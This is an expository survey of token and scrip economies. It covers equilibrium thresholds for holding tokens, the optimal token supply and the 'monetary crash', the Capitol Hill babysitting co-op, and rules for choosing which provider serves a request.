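In their textbook chapter *Money*, Hornstein and Krusell compare valued paper money to an asset bubble, since people believe in its value only because others do. They credit an earlier version of the idea to Samuelson, who in 1958 described an economy where the young give goods to the old in return for paper and expect the next generation to do the same for them.

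Lagos and colleagues call the value of such money tenuous, because there is always an equilibrium in which nobody accepts it. Acceptance could also rise and fall with a public event that has no bearing on trade, if everyone took the event as a cue. But money is also robust in the same model, in the sense that agents will accept a token that is costly to hold. In the example, providers would still work for a token that cost up to 0.14 per round to hold, about a seventh of the cost of a favour. If the token instead yielded its holder more than 0.47 per round, holders would keep it and it would stop circulating.

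Araujo and Guimarães think one can say which equilibrium agents will settle on. They add a number that drifts at random and represents the general state of the economy. If it rises extremely high, tokens become useful in themselves, and if it falls extremely low, using them becomes too costly. Both extremes can be arbitrarily remote. They are included only so that agents can't be certain that tokens will always be accepted or that they never will be.

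In a state just short of the region where tokens are useful, an agent will accept one because it will probably be able to use it soon. Agents one step further down know this and reason in the same way, so acceptance spreads downwards. Refusal spreads upwards from the bad region by the same logic. The size of the gains from trade determines whether acceptance or refusal prevails in the middle. Patient agents lean towards acceptance because they don't mind holding a token for a while.

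In the simplest version, where the state moves one step up or down with equal probability, suppose that δ = 0.9, half the agents hold tokens and ρ = 1. The basic condition then allows trade when b/c is at least 1.22. In the extended model, agents never accept tokens when b/c is below 1.73 and always accept them when it is above 2.19. Between those values, either can happen. At δ = 0.99, these three thresholds fall to 1.02, 1.16 and 1.31. All three approach 1 as δ does, so very patient agents use tokens whenever there is anything to gain from trade. A follow-up, *Coordination in the use of money* (2014), similarly finds that agents always coordinate on money if they meet often enough.

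The argument, though, requires each agent to work through a long chain of reasoning about what others will do in states that may never occur, and to trust everyone else to do the same. Araujo and Guimarães concede that the distance to the remote states could matter if agents cannot think that far ahead. For a new token among ordinary users, the 44% figure is probably more useful, because people have good reason to refuse the token unless they expect about that share of providers to accept it.

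## How many tokens an agent will work for

In the one-token economy, providers turned clients away because they could not hold a second token. Most token systems have no such limit, since an electronic account can hold any number. Agents still stop earning at some point because they discount the future.

Each token buys one favour, but an agent can spend only one token per round, so it must spend the tokens it already holds before it can use a new one. An agent that works now for its nth token cannot spend it sooner than n rounds from now, so the token is worth at most δⁿb. With δ = 0.9, b = 2 and c = 1, a seventh token is worth at most 0.96, which is less than the cost of the work, even if the agent finds a willing provider in every round. In practice, agents wait more than one round between purchases, so they stop working at fewer tokens than this bound allows.

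An agent's best plan is therefore to choose a threshold k and provide service only while it holds fewer than k tokens.

### The second token

In the earlier example of the one-token economy, δ = 0.9, ρ = 1/2 and there are tokens for half the agents. Suppose one token holder considers working for a second token while everyone else stops at one.

Compare this agent with two tokens and the same agent with one, facing the same meetings. Both have the chance q = ρ(1−m) = 1/4 per round of finding a willing provider, and until that happens nothing separates them. When it happens, both gain b, but one is left with a token and the other with none, and from then on the difference between them is V1 − V0. The second token is therefore worth as much as the first, reduced by the wait:

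V2 − V1 = [δq / (1 − δ(1−q))] × (V1 − V0)

The factor in brackets is 0.69, as it was for the wait of a single token. With these numbers the earlier formula for V1 − V0 comes to (b + c)/2.2, so working for a second token brings 0.9 × 0.69 × (b + c)/2.2, or 0.283(b + c). The holder declines if this is no more than c, which means

b/c ≤ (1 − 0.283)/0.283 = 2.53.

Stopping at one token is an equilibrium when a favour is worth between 1.44 and 2.53 times its cost. Below 1.44, nobody would work for a first token, and above 2.53, every holder would work for a second. A third token would be worth 0.69 times as much as the second, so a holder that won't work for a second has no reason to work for later ones.

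### Random pairs without a limit on holdings

Xu, van der Schaar and Zame (2013), in *Designing Exchange for Online Communities*, analyse a market where agents may hold any number of tokens. Agents meet in random pairs, as in the one-token economy. A favour always costs one token, nobody can borrow, and the population is so large that one agent's choices do not affect anybody else's prospects.

A client with a token should always spend it. An extra token can never be worth more than the one favour it will buy, so a client who can have that favour now gains nothing by saving. The best rule for a provider is always a threshold, meaning that it should work only while it holds fewer than a certain number of tokens. The agent's history does not matter, because only its current holding affects what it can do next.

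Let z be the share of agents with no tokens, and f the share who are "full", meaning that they have reached the threshold and refuse to serve. Let V(n) be the value of starting a round with n tokens, so that V(1) and V(0) are the earlier V1 and V0. Then

V(0) = ρ(1−z)(−c + δV(1)) + [1 − ρ(1−z)]δV(0)

V(n) = ρ(1−f)(b + δV(n−1)) + ρ(1−z)(−c + δV(n+1)) + [1 − ρ(1−f) − ρ(1−z)]δV(n), for n from 1 to k−1

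V(n) = ρ(1−f)(b + δV(n−1)) + [1 − ρ(1−f)]δV(n), for n = k and above.

These equations extend the pair for the one-token economy. In the middle line, the agent can spend a token with probability ρ(1−f) or earn one with probability ρ(1−z). The first line has no spending term, and the last has no earning term.

Threshold k is an equilibrium if the kth token is worth earning and the next one is not:

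δ[V(k) − V(k−1)] ≥ c ≥ δ[V(k+1) − V(k)].

(Formally, Xu and colleagues define a threshold so that agents serve while holding at most k tokens, but their results fit agents who stop when they reach k.)

The supply of tokens determines z and f. In a steady state, as many agents move from n tokens to n+1 as move back, so the share of agents holding n+1 is (1−z)/(1−f) times the share holding n. With k/2 tokens per agent, this ratio is 1, so every holding from 0 to k is equally common and z and f are both 1/(k+1). This supply also maximises the number of favours for a given threshold.

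A designer who recommends a threshold will not know b, c and δ exactly. Xu and colleagues therefore look for robust equilibria, which survive small errors in b/c and δ, and prove that all agents use the same threshold in every robust equilibrium. The only other possibility, in which some agents stop at k and others at k+1, is not robust because it requires agents to be exactly indifferent about earning one more token, and the slightest increase in δ would make all of them want it.

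A threshold of k tokens can be an equilibrium only if δ is high enough that agents keep earning until they have k tokens, and low enough that they then stop. Schaar, Xu and Zame (2013), in *Efficient online exchange via fiat money*, the journal version of the work, call the existence of such equilibria "a thorny problem". For each threshold, and any token supply that leaves some agents below it, an interval of δ meets both conditions. For any fixed δ, there is a corresponding interval of b/c.

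The value equations give these intervals for ρ = 1/2 and a supply of k/2:

| Threshold k | Tokens per agent | Range of b/c when δ = 0.9 | Range of δ when b/c = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.44 to 2.53 | 0.800 to 0.930 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.11 to 3.59 | 0.908 to 0.953 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3.24 to 5.47 | 0.947 to 0.968 |
| 4 | 2 | 5.09 to 8.52 | 0.966 to 0.977 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 8.07 to 13.41 | 0.976 to 0.983 |

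Xu and colleagues prove that the intervals for any two successive thresholds overlap and that neither contains the other. At δ = 0.9, every ratio above 1.44 therefore supports at least one threshold, and a ratio such as 2.3 supports two, each with its own token supply.

Agents with δ = 0.9 will hold five tokens only if a favour is worth at least eight times its cost. The threshold rises faster with patience. For a favour worth twice its cost, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.98 raises the threshold from one to five. But the interval of δ that supports each threshold narrows as the threshold rises, so a designer who wants a high threshold has to know quite precisely how patient the agents are.

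There is also a quick way to find a threshold that works. Let g = 1 + (1−δ)/(δρ), which for ρ = 1/2 is the least b/c that two fixed partners need. A holder's chance of spending in any round is at most ρ, so each further token is worth at most 1/g times the one before. This limits how many tokens can be worth earning. Xu and colleagues prove that, with a supply of k/2, every usable threshold lies between

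ln(1 + b/c)/ln(2g) − 1 and ln(2b/c)/ln(g).

For b/c = 2 and δ = 0.9, these bounds are 0.2 and 6.9, while the only threshold that works is 1. At δ = 0.99, they are 0.5 and 69. The bounds are loose, but a designer can search between them by repeatedly halving the range. At δ = 0.99, the designer would try 35 and then 17, which are both too high, and then 8, which works.

### One request and many volunteers

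In random pairs, a client with a token goes unserved if the one provider it meets already has as many tokens as it will work for, even if thousands of others would work. Friedman, Halpern and Kash (2006), in *Efficiency and Nash Equilibria in a Scrip System for P2P Networks*, had file-sharing networks in mind, where a request can reach many users at once. Scrip is currency that a private organisation issues for its own use. As examples outside computing, Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2012), in *An Equilibrium Analysis of Scrip Systems*, mention its use in company towns that were short of cash and in an attempt to reduce robberies of bus drivers in Washington DC.

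In the model, one randomly chosen agent wants service in each round. Each other agent has some probability of being able to provide it, perhaps because not everyone has the requested file. The agents who can provide it choose whether to volunteer, and the system picks one volunteer at random. The requester gains b and pays one token, and the volunteer loses c and receives the token. Agents may differ in their costs, benefits, patience, how often they want service and how likely the system is to pick them.

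Only one agent makes a request each round, so an agent in a large population waits many rounds for its turn. Kash and colleagues therefore make rounds shorter as the number of agents, n, grows. They use a discount factor of 1 − (1−δ)/n per round and show that this is the only choice that makes the value of having all one's requests met independent of n. Below, a "period" is n rounds, in which an agent makes one request on average.

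An extra token is useful to an agent only once, as one can see by comparing two agents who face the same opportunities, one of whom has one more token. The richer agent can copy the poorer one until the poorer one wants service and can't pay. The richer one then gets the favour, and afterwards the two are in the same position. So an agent that works for its kth token pays c now and gains b at the moment when it would otherwise have been out of tokens. The best threshold is the largest k for which

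c ≤ b × E[D(k)],

where D(k) is the discount on a payoff that arrives when an agent who starts with k tokens, and tops up whenever it holds fewer than k, finally runs out. E[D(k)] is the average of this discount over all the ways things could go.

The same rule works for random pairs. In the one-token example, E[D(1)] is 0.69 and E[D(2)] is 0.395, and their reciprocals are again 1.44 and 2.53.

### Who ends up with how many tokens

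To apply the rule, an agent must know how easily it can earn tokens, which depends on how many others have tokens to spend and how many are competing for the work. Kash and colleagues prove that if everyone uses a threshold, a large population settles into a predictable distribution of tokens and almost always stays close to it.

Suppose first that all agents are alike. Any transfer of a token between two agents is as likely as the reverse transfer, so in the long run every way of allocating the tokens among the agents is equally likely. But some distributions correspond to many more allocations than others. If 100 agents share two tokens, there are 4,950 ways for two agents to have one each and only 100 ways for one agent to have both. With thousands of agents, nearly all allocations have a distribution close to the one with the highest entropy for the given supply and threshold.

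If agents differ, some allocations are more likely than others, and the distribution that emerges minimises relative entropy instead. Relative entropy measures how far a distribution d is from a reference distribution q, and equals the sum of d × log(d/q) over all types and holdings. Here q describes agents who earn and spend independently of one another. If ω is how often a type gets a chance to earn relative to how often it wants to spend, the share of that type holding i tokens is proportional to (λω)^i, up to the type's threshold. The number λ is the same for all agents and is set so that the average holding equals the supply m.

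For instance, suppose there are two tokens per agent and all agents stop volunteering when they hold five, but half the agents are twice as likely as the rest to get the job when they volunteer. The popular half then hold 2.9 tokens on average and the others 1.1, and 12% of the popular agents have no tokens, compared with 44% of the others.

With identical agents, ω is 1 and each holding is λ times as common as the one below it. Xu and colleagues find the same pattern in random pairs, so the distribution of tokens doesn't depend on how agents find each other, as long as the supply and the threshold are the same.

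Kash and colleagues also simulated the model with identical agents, a threshold of five and two tokens per agent. When 5,000 agents started at the predicted distribution, the Euclidean distance between the actual and predicted shares of agents holding each number of tokens never exceeded 0.001 in a million rounds. In another simulation, 1,000 agents started from an extreme distribution where everyone had either no tokens or five. After an average of three rounds per agent, the distance had fallen to 0.001.

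### Finding an equilibrium by repeated replies

If the other agents use higher thresholds, more of them volunteer and each has a smaller chance of getting the work. An agent will then run out of tokens sooner, so an extra token is worth more to it and it should use a higher threshold too. Economists call this property strategic complementarity, and it makes equilibria easy to find. One can start by assuming that everyone always volunteers, work out the best reply, assume that everyone uses that, and repeat. The thresholds can only fall at each step, so the process must eventually stop at an equilibrium.

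Here is the process for identical agents with two tokens each on average, δ = 0.9 and b/c = 2. The middle columns show E[D(k)], the share of b that an agent can expect to recover from its kth token. The token is worth earning if this share is at least 0.5.

| Others stop at | 1st token | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Best threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 4 |
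| 4 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 3 |

When all other agents stop working at three tokens, an agent's best reply is also to stop at three, so the process ends there. In this equilibrium 12% of agents have no tokens, 18% have one, 28% have two, and 42% have three and refuse work.

The process always finds the equilibrium with the highest threshold, but there may be others. Never volunteering is one, as universal refusal was in the one-token economy. There can also be several in which agents work, as in random pairs with δ = 0.9, b/c = 2 and half a token per agent. If everyone else stops at one token, an agent values a second at 0.85 and declines it. If everyone else stops at two, fewer agents hold tokens. Some 62% have none and only 12% are full, so a holder can spend a token in 44% of rounds instead of 25%. A second token is then worth 1.13,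 more than the cost of earning it, while a third is worth only 0.91. The same supply therefore supports thresholds of zero, one and two, and which one agents use depends on what they expect of each other.

Kash and colleagues concentrate on the equilibrium with the highest threshold. Agents who start with a high threshold and adjust will reach it, and they will return to it after a small disturbance, which isn't true of every equilibrium between it and the one where no one works. In their model it also has the lowest welfare of any equilibrium where agents work, so a welfare guarantee that holds there holds for the others too.

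### What the proofs require

Kash and colleagues show that for any small ε, if the population is large enough and agents are patient enough, there is an approximate equilibrium with thresholds greater than zero, in which no agent can gain more than ε by deviating. The equilibrium is approximate because their threshold rule treats the chances of earning and spending as fixed, but in a finite population these chances only come close to the predicted values, with high probability and after some time. High patience makes the early rounds unimportant and ensures that agents want to work at all. How high δ must be may depend on the size of the population, although Kash and colleagues suspect from their simulations that the system settles fast enough to avoid this.

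Even an agent that knows the whole history of the game and everyone's current holdings can do little better with a more complicated strategy than with a threshold that depends only on its own holding. Kash and colleagues do not rule out other kinds of equilibria, but if the software uses a suitable threshold by default, hardly anyone has a reason to change it.

Xu and colleagues prove exact results at any δ, but only for an infinite population that is already in its steady state. They don't know whether agents who follow the recommended threshold would ever reach that state from another starting point. They concede that the threshold is very likely not the best reply before the population reaches the steady state, and ask, "so why should agents follow it?" Kash and colleagues partly answer this for the volunteer model with simulations in which the disturbance ends so quickly that an agent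 would lose little by sticking to its threshold. But the simulated agents always followed their thresholds, so the simulations can't show that real agents would do the same.

The two groups have criticised each other's models. Xu and colleagues found the early scrip papers "puzzling in several dimensions", partly because they modelled a finite population with a notion of equilibrium that seemed to make sense only for an infinite one, and only in the steady state. They also called some of the proofs mysterious and objected that the papers covered only the limit of perfect patience. Xu, Zame and van der Schaar, in *Token-Based Incentive Protocol Design for Online Exchange Systems*, add that the scrip papers assume agents use threshold strategies, whereas their own paper proves it.

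The last criticism is not quite fair, because *Optimizing Scrip Systems* had already cited the 2006 paper's proof that a threshold equilibrium exists for identical agents, and Kash and colleagues later proved that thresholds are nearly the best reply when agents differ. Their ε also answers the complaint about finite populations, since it measures how far a finite population may be from the ideal one. The complaint about patience is stronger, because Kash and colleagues show that a high enough δ exists without saying how high, whereas Xu and colleagues can say which thresholds work at δ = 0.9.

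Kash and colleagues object to random matching. If a client's partner happens not to have the file, the model has to count this as a refusal. They also argue that agents should decide whether to volunteer before anyone is matched, because if one agent is unwilling, others will doubtless be willing. Finally, they object that it is unclear what it would mean for the client to defect. This objection applies to the prisoner's dilemma but not to the helping game, where the client has no such choice.

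In the one-token example, if a holder could always find a willing provider, the return rate would be 1/2 instead of 1/4, and the least b/c would fall from 1.44 to 1.22. Random pairing is a fair model of chance meetings, but it understates how well tokens can work on a website that can send a request to anyone.

Both models also fix the price of a favour at one token, and the thresholds depend on this. Xu and colleagues point out that if agents could ask for several tokens, even a rich agent would work for a high enough price, and agents could accumulate tokens without limit. Kash and colleagues expect competition to keep prices roughly fixed when many agents can meet each request. When few can, the price may vary widely, and those few could form a cartel. If favours differ in value, agents may also no longer buy at every opportunity, because an agent with few tokens left is better off skipping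 a minor favour and saving its token for a more valuable one.

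## How many tokens should circulate and who should earn them

In the 1970s about 150 couples on Capitol Hill in Washington, D.C., ran a babysitting cooperative. Couples earned coupons, each worth half an hour of sitting, by looking after other couples' children, and spent them on sitters when they went out. *Monetary Theory and the Great Capitol Hill Baby Sitting Co-op Crisis* (Sweeney and Sweeney, 1977), written by two former members, describes how the system broke down twice, for opposite reasons.

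At first there were too few coupons. The co-op gave each new couple twenty hours' worth and took the same amount back when the couple left. It also charged yearly dues in coupons and did not spend all of them, so coupons gradually dropped out of circulation. Couples wanted a reserve for important evenings, so they stayed in and offered to babysit. But a couple could earn a coupon only when another couple went out, so the more everyone tried to save, the less work there was. The members tried rules, including one that required couples to go out a certain number of times, but these failed. Then they issued more coupons, giving newcomers thirty hours' worth and asking for only twenty back. Couples felt safe spending again, which made coupons easy to earn.

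But every couple that joined and later left now added ten hours' worth of coupons to the supply. Within a few years most couples had all they expected to need, and those who wanted to go out could not find a sitter. Krugman, who made the story famous in his books and in Slate, used it to explain recessions.

Token models predict the second breakdown, because their agents stop working once they hold enough tokens. They reproduce the first less well. In the models every favour is worth the same, so a client with a token always spends it and a shortage does harm only by leaving agents with nothing to spend, whereas the couples had good reason to save their coupons for better evenings. Johnson and colleagues suspect that their model has no such slump because its agents all value service equally and at all times. *The Great Capitol Hill Baby Sitting Co-op* (2007) presents another model of the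 co-op, which addresses the best quantity of coupons and fared well in a laboratory experiment.

### What random pairing wastes

When agents meet in random pairs, a favour takes place if the client has a token and the provider is still willing to earn one. If z is the share of agents with no tokens and f the share who have reached their threshold, efficiency is

(1 − z)(1 − f).

If everyone stops working at k tokens and there are k/2 tokens per agent, z and f are both 1/(k+1), because every holding from 0 to k is equally common. Efficiency is then

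(k/(k+1))².

With a threshold of k = 1 and half a token per agent, 25% of requests are served, as in the one-token economy. The share rises to 64% with k = 4 and two tokens per agent, and to 81% with k = 9 and 4.5 tokens per agent. Reaching 90% requires k = 19.

This supply is best for a fixed threshold, but Xu and colleagues show that a high threshold is useless without a large supply. With one token per agent, efficiency cannot exceed two-thirds, however high the threshold.

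Agents are willing to hold more tokens when δ or b/c is higher, so efficiency approaches 100% as either grows. Efficiency is 79% in the earlier example with b/c = 2 and δ = 0.99, where agents stop at eight tokens. Xu and colleagues' formula for a guaranteed minimum gives only 12% in this case. A threshold of three would produce zero efficiency with such patient agents, because they would want to keep earning beyond three. Even where a threshold of three is an equilibrium, efficiency is at most 56%.

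### Why half the threshold may be the wrong supply

The rule of half the threshold treats the threshold as fixed. But agents choose their thresholds, and their choice depends on the supply.

Suppose δ = 0.9, b = 2 and c = 1, and everyone is in a pair each round. With one token per agent and everyone working until they hold two, efficiency would be 44%. But a second token would be worth only 0.975 to an agent, slightly less than the cost c of earning it, so nobody would work for it. If the supply per agent is half the threshold, only a threshold of one works here, which gives half a token per agent and an efficiency of 25%.

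Suppose the designer issues 0.9 tokens per agent. If everyone stops earning at two, 28% of agents hold two tokens instead of 33%, so an agent with a token finds a willing provider a little sooner. This raises the value of a second token to 1.004, just enough to make it worth earning. Efficiency is again 44%, because the extra willing providers almost make up for the extra clients who cannot pay. The designer therefore gets nearly the full benefit of a threshold of two by issuing slightly fewer tokens per agent than half the threshold.

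With 0.8 tokens per agent, efficiency is 43%. This supply is risky because nobody works above about 0.91 tokens per agent. A second token is worth 1.03, which leaves a small margin for error.

Xu and colleagues note that other economists had found the best supply to be half the threshold in models that cap how many tokens an agent may hold. In those models, the cap makes agents stop working, so the supply only has to distribute the tokens well. In an online system where nobody can see or limit an agent's holdings, the supply must also give agents a reason to keep working.

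### The monetary crash

A system that can send a request to everyone wastes much less, because it needs only one willing provider. If 1% of agents can meet a given request and 1,000 agents are willing to work, at least one willing agent can meet it 99.99% of the time. Kash, Friedman and Halpern, in *Optimizing Scrip Systems*, therefore ignore the chance that nobody volunteers. The only requests lost are then those of clients without a token, so efficiency is 1 − z, where z is the share of agents without a token. With k/2 tokens per agent, efficiency is k/(k+1), or 50%, 80% and 90% for thresholds k of 1, 4 and 9.

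Full agents no longer cause any loss here, so the best supply is more than half the threshold. The table continues the earlier example of the volunteer model, with identical agents, δ = 0.9 and a favour worth twice its cost. For each supply, it shows the equilibrium with the highest threshold.

| Tokens per agent | Threshold | Agents with no tokens | Requests served |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 5 | 66% | 34% |
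| 1 | 4 | 46% | 54% |
| 1.5 | 4 | 31% | 69% |
| 2 | 3 | 12% | 88% |
| 2.1 | 3 | 10% | 90% |
| 2.2 | 0 | – | 0% |

More tokens make agents less eager to work, so the threshold falls from five to three. Even so, fewer agents run out and more requests are served until the supply reaches about 2.12 tokens per agent, above which nobody works.

With 2.2 tokens per agent, the market collapses in two steps. If everyone stopped earning at three tokens, nearly everyone would have at least one to spend, so work would be easy to get, and a third token would go unspent for so long that it would be worth only 0.96 times the cost of earning it. Agents would therefore stop at two. But if everyone stops at two, they can hold at most two tokens each on average, and there are 2.2, so soon everyone has as many as they want and no one will serve.

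Kash, Friedman and Halpern prove that this happens in general if the population is large and agents are patient. Below a critical average supply of tokens, m*, there is an equilibrium in which agents work. In the equilibrium with the highest threshold, the share of agents without tokens never rises as the supply increases toward m*. Above m*, no threshold greater than zero is an equilibrium, however many tokens are added.

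One example of the crash has 1,000 agents of two types, with δ = 0.95. Every agent gains 1 from receiving a favour and can meet any request. Providing a favour costs 0.05 for 30% of the agents and 0.15 for the rest. As the average number of tokens per agent increases, total welfare rises and then drops abruptly to zero, even though the benefit of a favour is almost seven times the higher cost.

The best supply is therefore just below m*, but aiming for it is risky. In the table, going from 2 to 2.1 tokens per agent adds two percentage points, but going to 2.2 loses everything. A designer who doesn't know exactly how much agents value favours, or how patient they are, should stay well below the critical supply. Agents who serve for free lower the critical supply.

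### Prices and newcomers

A crash can happen only if the price is fixed. When a token always buys one favour, an excess of tokens makes agents wait longer before they need the next one, until earning another is not worth the effort. If providers could charge more, a higher price would remove the excess. At 1.1 tokens per favour, 2.2 tokens buy as much as 2 did before, and 88% of requests are once again served.

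Kash, Friedman and Halpern therefore expect that prices free to move would rise as the supply grew and prevent a crash. They still see a case for fixed prices, because floating prices bring speculation, booms and busts, and agents have to spend effort working out what to charge. As a compromise, they suggest that the designer change the price from time to time. If a crash occurs, the designer can infer that the price is somewhat too low, and probably not far from a very good one. This works if the changes come slowly enough for agents to ignore them when deciding whether to work, since agents who expected the price to rise soon would have a reason to put off working.

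Changing the price also solves the token shortage that growth creates. Suppose 1,000 agents share 2,000 tokens, and another 1,000 agents join with none. The average falls from two tokens to one, and the share of requests served falls from 88% to 54%. If the designer halves the price, each token buys two favours and the system behaves as it did before. Each agent's software can make this adjustment on its own if it knows roughly how many agents there are. In a growing system the price only falls, so an agent gains nothing by waiting to work. It might gain a little by postponing a purchase, but most requests for information or computing lose their value if delayed.

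The alternative is to give each newcomer some tokens, as the co-op did, but existing agents can then leave and rejoin to collect them. In the one-token economy, coming back as a newcomer with a free token would be worth 1.36 to an agent that has none. Working for a token is worth less, because the work lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and the token can't be used until the next round. An agent that can rejoin at will would therefore never work. If newcomers start with no tokens, no agent gains by rejoining.

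The co-op's original rule, which required a couple leaving to return the coupons it had been given, would also have removed the temptation to leave and rejoin, as long as the co-op could enforce it. The later rule did not, because it offered ten free hours to any couple that did so. Neighbours who know one another would probably have noticed, but an online system usually wouldn't detect it, so it should start newcomers with no tokens.

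A newcomer that starts with no tokens must work before it can get help, and it may give up if work is hard to find. But when the average supply is close to the critical level, few agents have no tokens and many already hold as many as they want, so a newcomer that volunteers soon finds work.

### Letting the agent with the fewest tokens serve

So far, chance has decided which volunteer earns the token. Johnson and colleagues ask who should earn it if the system can choose. One of N agents makes a request each round, as in the volunteer model, but a rule known to everyone selects the provider. They prove that, for a given number of tokens, total welfare is highest when the agent with the fewest tokens serves.

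A request fails only when the client has no token, so the aim is to keep as few agents as possible at zero. A token is more useful to an agent with none, who otherwise couldn't pay next time, than to one who already has five. The value of a distribution of tokens doesn't depend on which agent holds how many, and averaging two equally good distributions never gives a worse one. Moving a token from a richer agent to a poorer one therefore never lowers the value.

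With this selection rule, if there are at least as many tokens as agents and everybody serves when called, in the long run at most one agent at a time has no tokens. Whenever a client spends its last token while another agent has none, the agent with none gets the job and the token, so the number of agents without tokens cannot grow. With 150 couples and 150 coupons, at least 149 out of 150 requests would succeed. Under random selection, half the couples would have no coupons at any moment if nobody ever refused to work.

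But agents must have a reason to serve when called, so Johnson and colleagues add a punishment for refusing. An agent that refuses gets no service from anyone who has kept to the rules, so its future is worth zero. The system therefore needs a record, visible to everyone, of who has refused, as well as tokens. Given this threat, an agent serves as long as its future in the system is worth more than the cost of the favour.

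The agent most likely to quit is one with no tokens. It has to serve now and may have to serve several more times before it gets to make a request. If

b/c ≥ N/δ

it will stay whatever the number of tokens. With probability 1/N it will make the next request, and the token it has just earned will then buy a favour worth b. If that single chance already covers the cost, later ones don't matter. The condition is very demanding in a large group. With 150 couples, a favour would have to be worth at least 150 times its cost. (δ here applies to each request, not to each agent's turn to make one.)

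When the condition fails, too many tokens can stop agents from serving. Each extra token held by someone else may mean another favour for an agent with few tokens to do, so adding a token makes everyone but its owner worse off, at least in the range of b/c and δ that the proof covers. Above a certain supply, an agent with few tokens would rather never be served again than keep serving others. Johnson and colleagues prove that this upper bound rises with δ and b/c for much of the range, and their calculations for three agents suggest that it does elsewhere too.

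The effect is easy to calculate for two agents, because each can be served only by the other. At δ = 0.9, they can have at most one token between them if b/c is 1.3, two if it is 1.4 and four if it is 1.5. From about 1.6 upwards, any number works. Greater patience also raises the limit, and at b/c = 1.4, increasing δ from 0.9 to 0.95 removes it. The general condition requires a ratio of 2.22 at δ = 0.9, which is much stricter than necessary here.

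The rule favouring the poor is proved best only for a fixed number of tokens, and it is not always best overall. In some of Johnson and colleagues' numerical examples, random selection serves more requests because it allows many more tokens to circulate before anyone quits. Kash, Friedman and Halpern had foreseen a similar problem in a system where agents are free to refuse. If the poorest volunteer always gets the job, running out of tokens matters less, so agents have less reason to save and the crash may come sooner. They could not analyse this case rigorously, because their method requires an agent's chance of being chosen to be independent of how many tokens it has.

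### When few agents can meet a request

Ashlagi, Kerimov and Tamuz (2024), in *The Power of Two in Token Systems*, found that choosing the poorest provider requires only two candidates.

In one model, agents all start with a balance of zero and may go into debt without limit. Each round, a random agent makes a request, and d randomly chosen agents are available to meet it. The available agent with the lowest balance meets the request and receives a token from the agent who made it. The question is whether balances stay near zero, because otherwise some agents pile up tokens they can't use and others build up debts they will never work off.

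When only one provider is available, each agent's balance goes up and down at random with nothing to pull it back, so it tends to wander further from zero over time. With four or more agents, there is a time after which the balances are never all zero at once.

To see what a second candidate changes, add up the squares of all the balances as a measure of how unequal they are. A favour increases the client's square when the client is in debt and the provider's when the provider is in credit. Altogether the sum changes by

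2 × (provider's balance − client's balance) + 2.

The client is a random agent, so its balance is zero on average. If the provider is also random, its balance is zero on average too, and the sum of squared balances grows by an average of 2 with every favour, without limit. If the provider is the poorer of two random agents, its balance is below zero on average by half the gap between the two candidates. The sum then changes by 2 minus the average gap, so inequality shrinks when two random agents differ by more than two tokens on average.

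Ashlagi and colleagues prove that token balances are stable for any number of identical agents when d is at least 2. In a simulation with 50 agents and d = 2, an agent's balance was within one token of zero 62% of the time, within two 86% of the time and within three 95% of the time. In a very large population, the chance that an agent's balance is more than M tokens from zero is at most (1/2)^M.

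Ashlagi and colleagues had kidney exchange in mind, where hospitals pool patients who have willing but incompatible donors. Hospitals tend to match their easy cases internally and submit the hard ones. In the proposed system, a hospital loses a token when the pool uses one of its easily matched pairs, so hospitals that have contributed a lot have low balances, and their hard-to-match patients get priority. Ashlagi and colleagues simulated this rule with data from the National Kidney Registry, an American exchange platform, and found that balances stayed close to zero even though the hospitals differed widely in size. Cooperation requires stable balances, but the model leaves out the hospitals' own decisions, so the result doesn't prove that a hospital would choose to contribute.

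The two candidates must also come from the whole population. Sentenac, Yang and Yu (2026), in *When do token systems stabilize?*, let each agent have its own list of possible providers and found the exact condition for stability. For every group of agents,

chance that someone in the group is available ≥ chance that the request comes from the group,

and the two may be equal only if the group deals entirely with itself. If a group makes requests more often than any of its members gets the chance to serve, its combined balance must sink, whoever the system selects. Sentenac and colleagues also prove that choosing the poorest candidate works whenever any rule of this kind does.

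Suppose one agent in the centre can trade with four others, who can't trade with each other. For each request, the system draws two candidates at random from the client and its trading partners. A client that draws itself may serve itself, and then no token moves. The outer four make 80% of the requests. At least one of them is a candidate for 96% of the centre's requests and 75% of their own, or 79.2% of all requests. This is 0.8 percentage points below the share they make, so their debts grow without limit and the central agent accumulates tokens. With three outer agents instead of four, the system is stable.

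In a large random network, agents who happen to have few partners are most at risk because they seldom get a chance to earn. Sentenac and colleagues show that with two candidates per request, agents need on average more than about 6.5 × ln N partners, which is 45 in a population of 1,000. With three candidates, they need about 23. A small choice of providers is therefore enough only if the network is fairly dense. Networks divided into communities can also fail because a whole community gets too little work, even if each of its members has many partners.

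### Debt limits and default

Instead of issuing tokens, a system can keep balances that start at zero and let each agent go into debt up to a limit L. This is equivalent to a token system in which every agent starts with L tokens and always holds its balance plus L. An agent at its debt limit has no tokens, and a favour moves one unit from client to provider in both systems. The average number of tokens per agent, m, is L.

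The results on token supply therefore apply to the debt limit too. In the volunteer model with δ = 0.9 and b/c = 2, two tokens per agent and a threshold of three are equivalent to a debt limit of two favours, with agents who stop working once they are one favour in credit. With a debt limit of three favours, nobody would work, because that is equivalent to three tokens per agent, which is above the critical supply of 2.12. Newcomers who start with no tokens are already at the debt limit, so they must serve someone before anyone serves them.

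This also qualifies Kash, Friedman and Halpern's suggestion that letting agents borrow could be an important improvement, provided that the designer can prevent abuse. Letting everyone borrow the same amount only increases the supply of tokens, which helps a system that has too few but can crash one that already has enough.

Agents default when they leave without working off what they owe. Nobody is formally in debt in a token system, but an agent that spends its starting allowance and leaves does the same damage, because it never repays the favours it received. The tokens it spent stay with the others. In the example with two tokens per agent, if 6% of agents did this, the rest would have 2.13 each, which is just above the critical supply, and a system that had been serving 88% of requests could stop. If the designer gave allowances to newcomers who replaced them, the supply per agent would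 rise with every round of departures, as it did in the co-op.

Whether agents want to default depends on whether the system can make them work. If they may refuse, an agent with no tokens gains nothing by leaving, since it can stay and do nothing. It might still leave for outside reasons, as couples leave a babysitting co-op when their children grow up, or leave and return under a new name if newcomers receive an allowance. If the system can order the poorest agent to work, that agent may gain by leaving, which is why Johnson and colleagues set an upper bound on the number of tokens.

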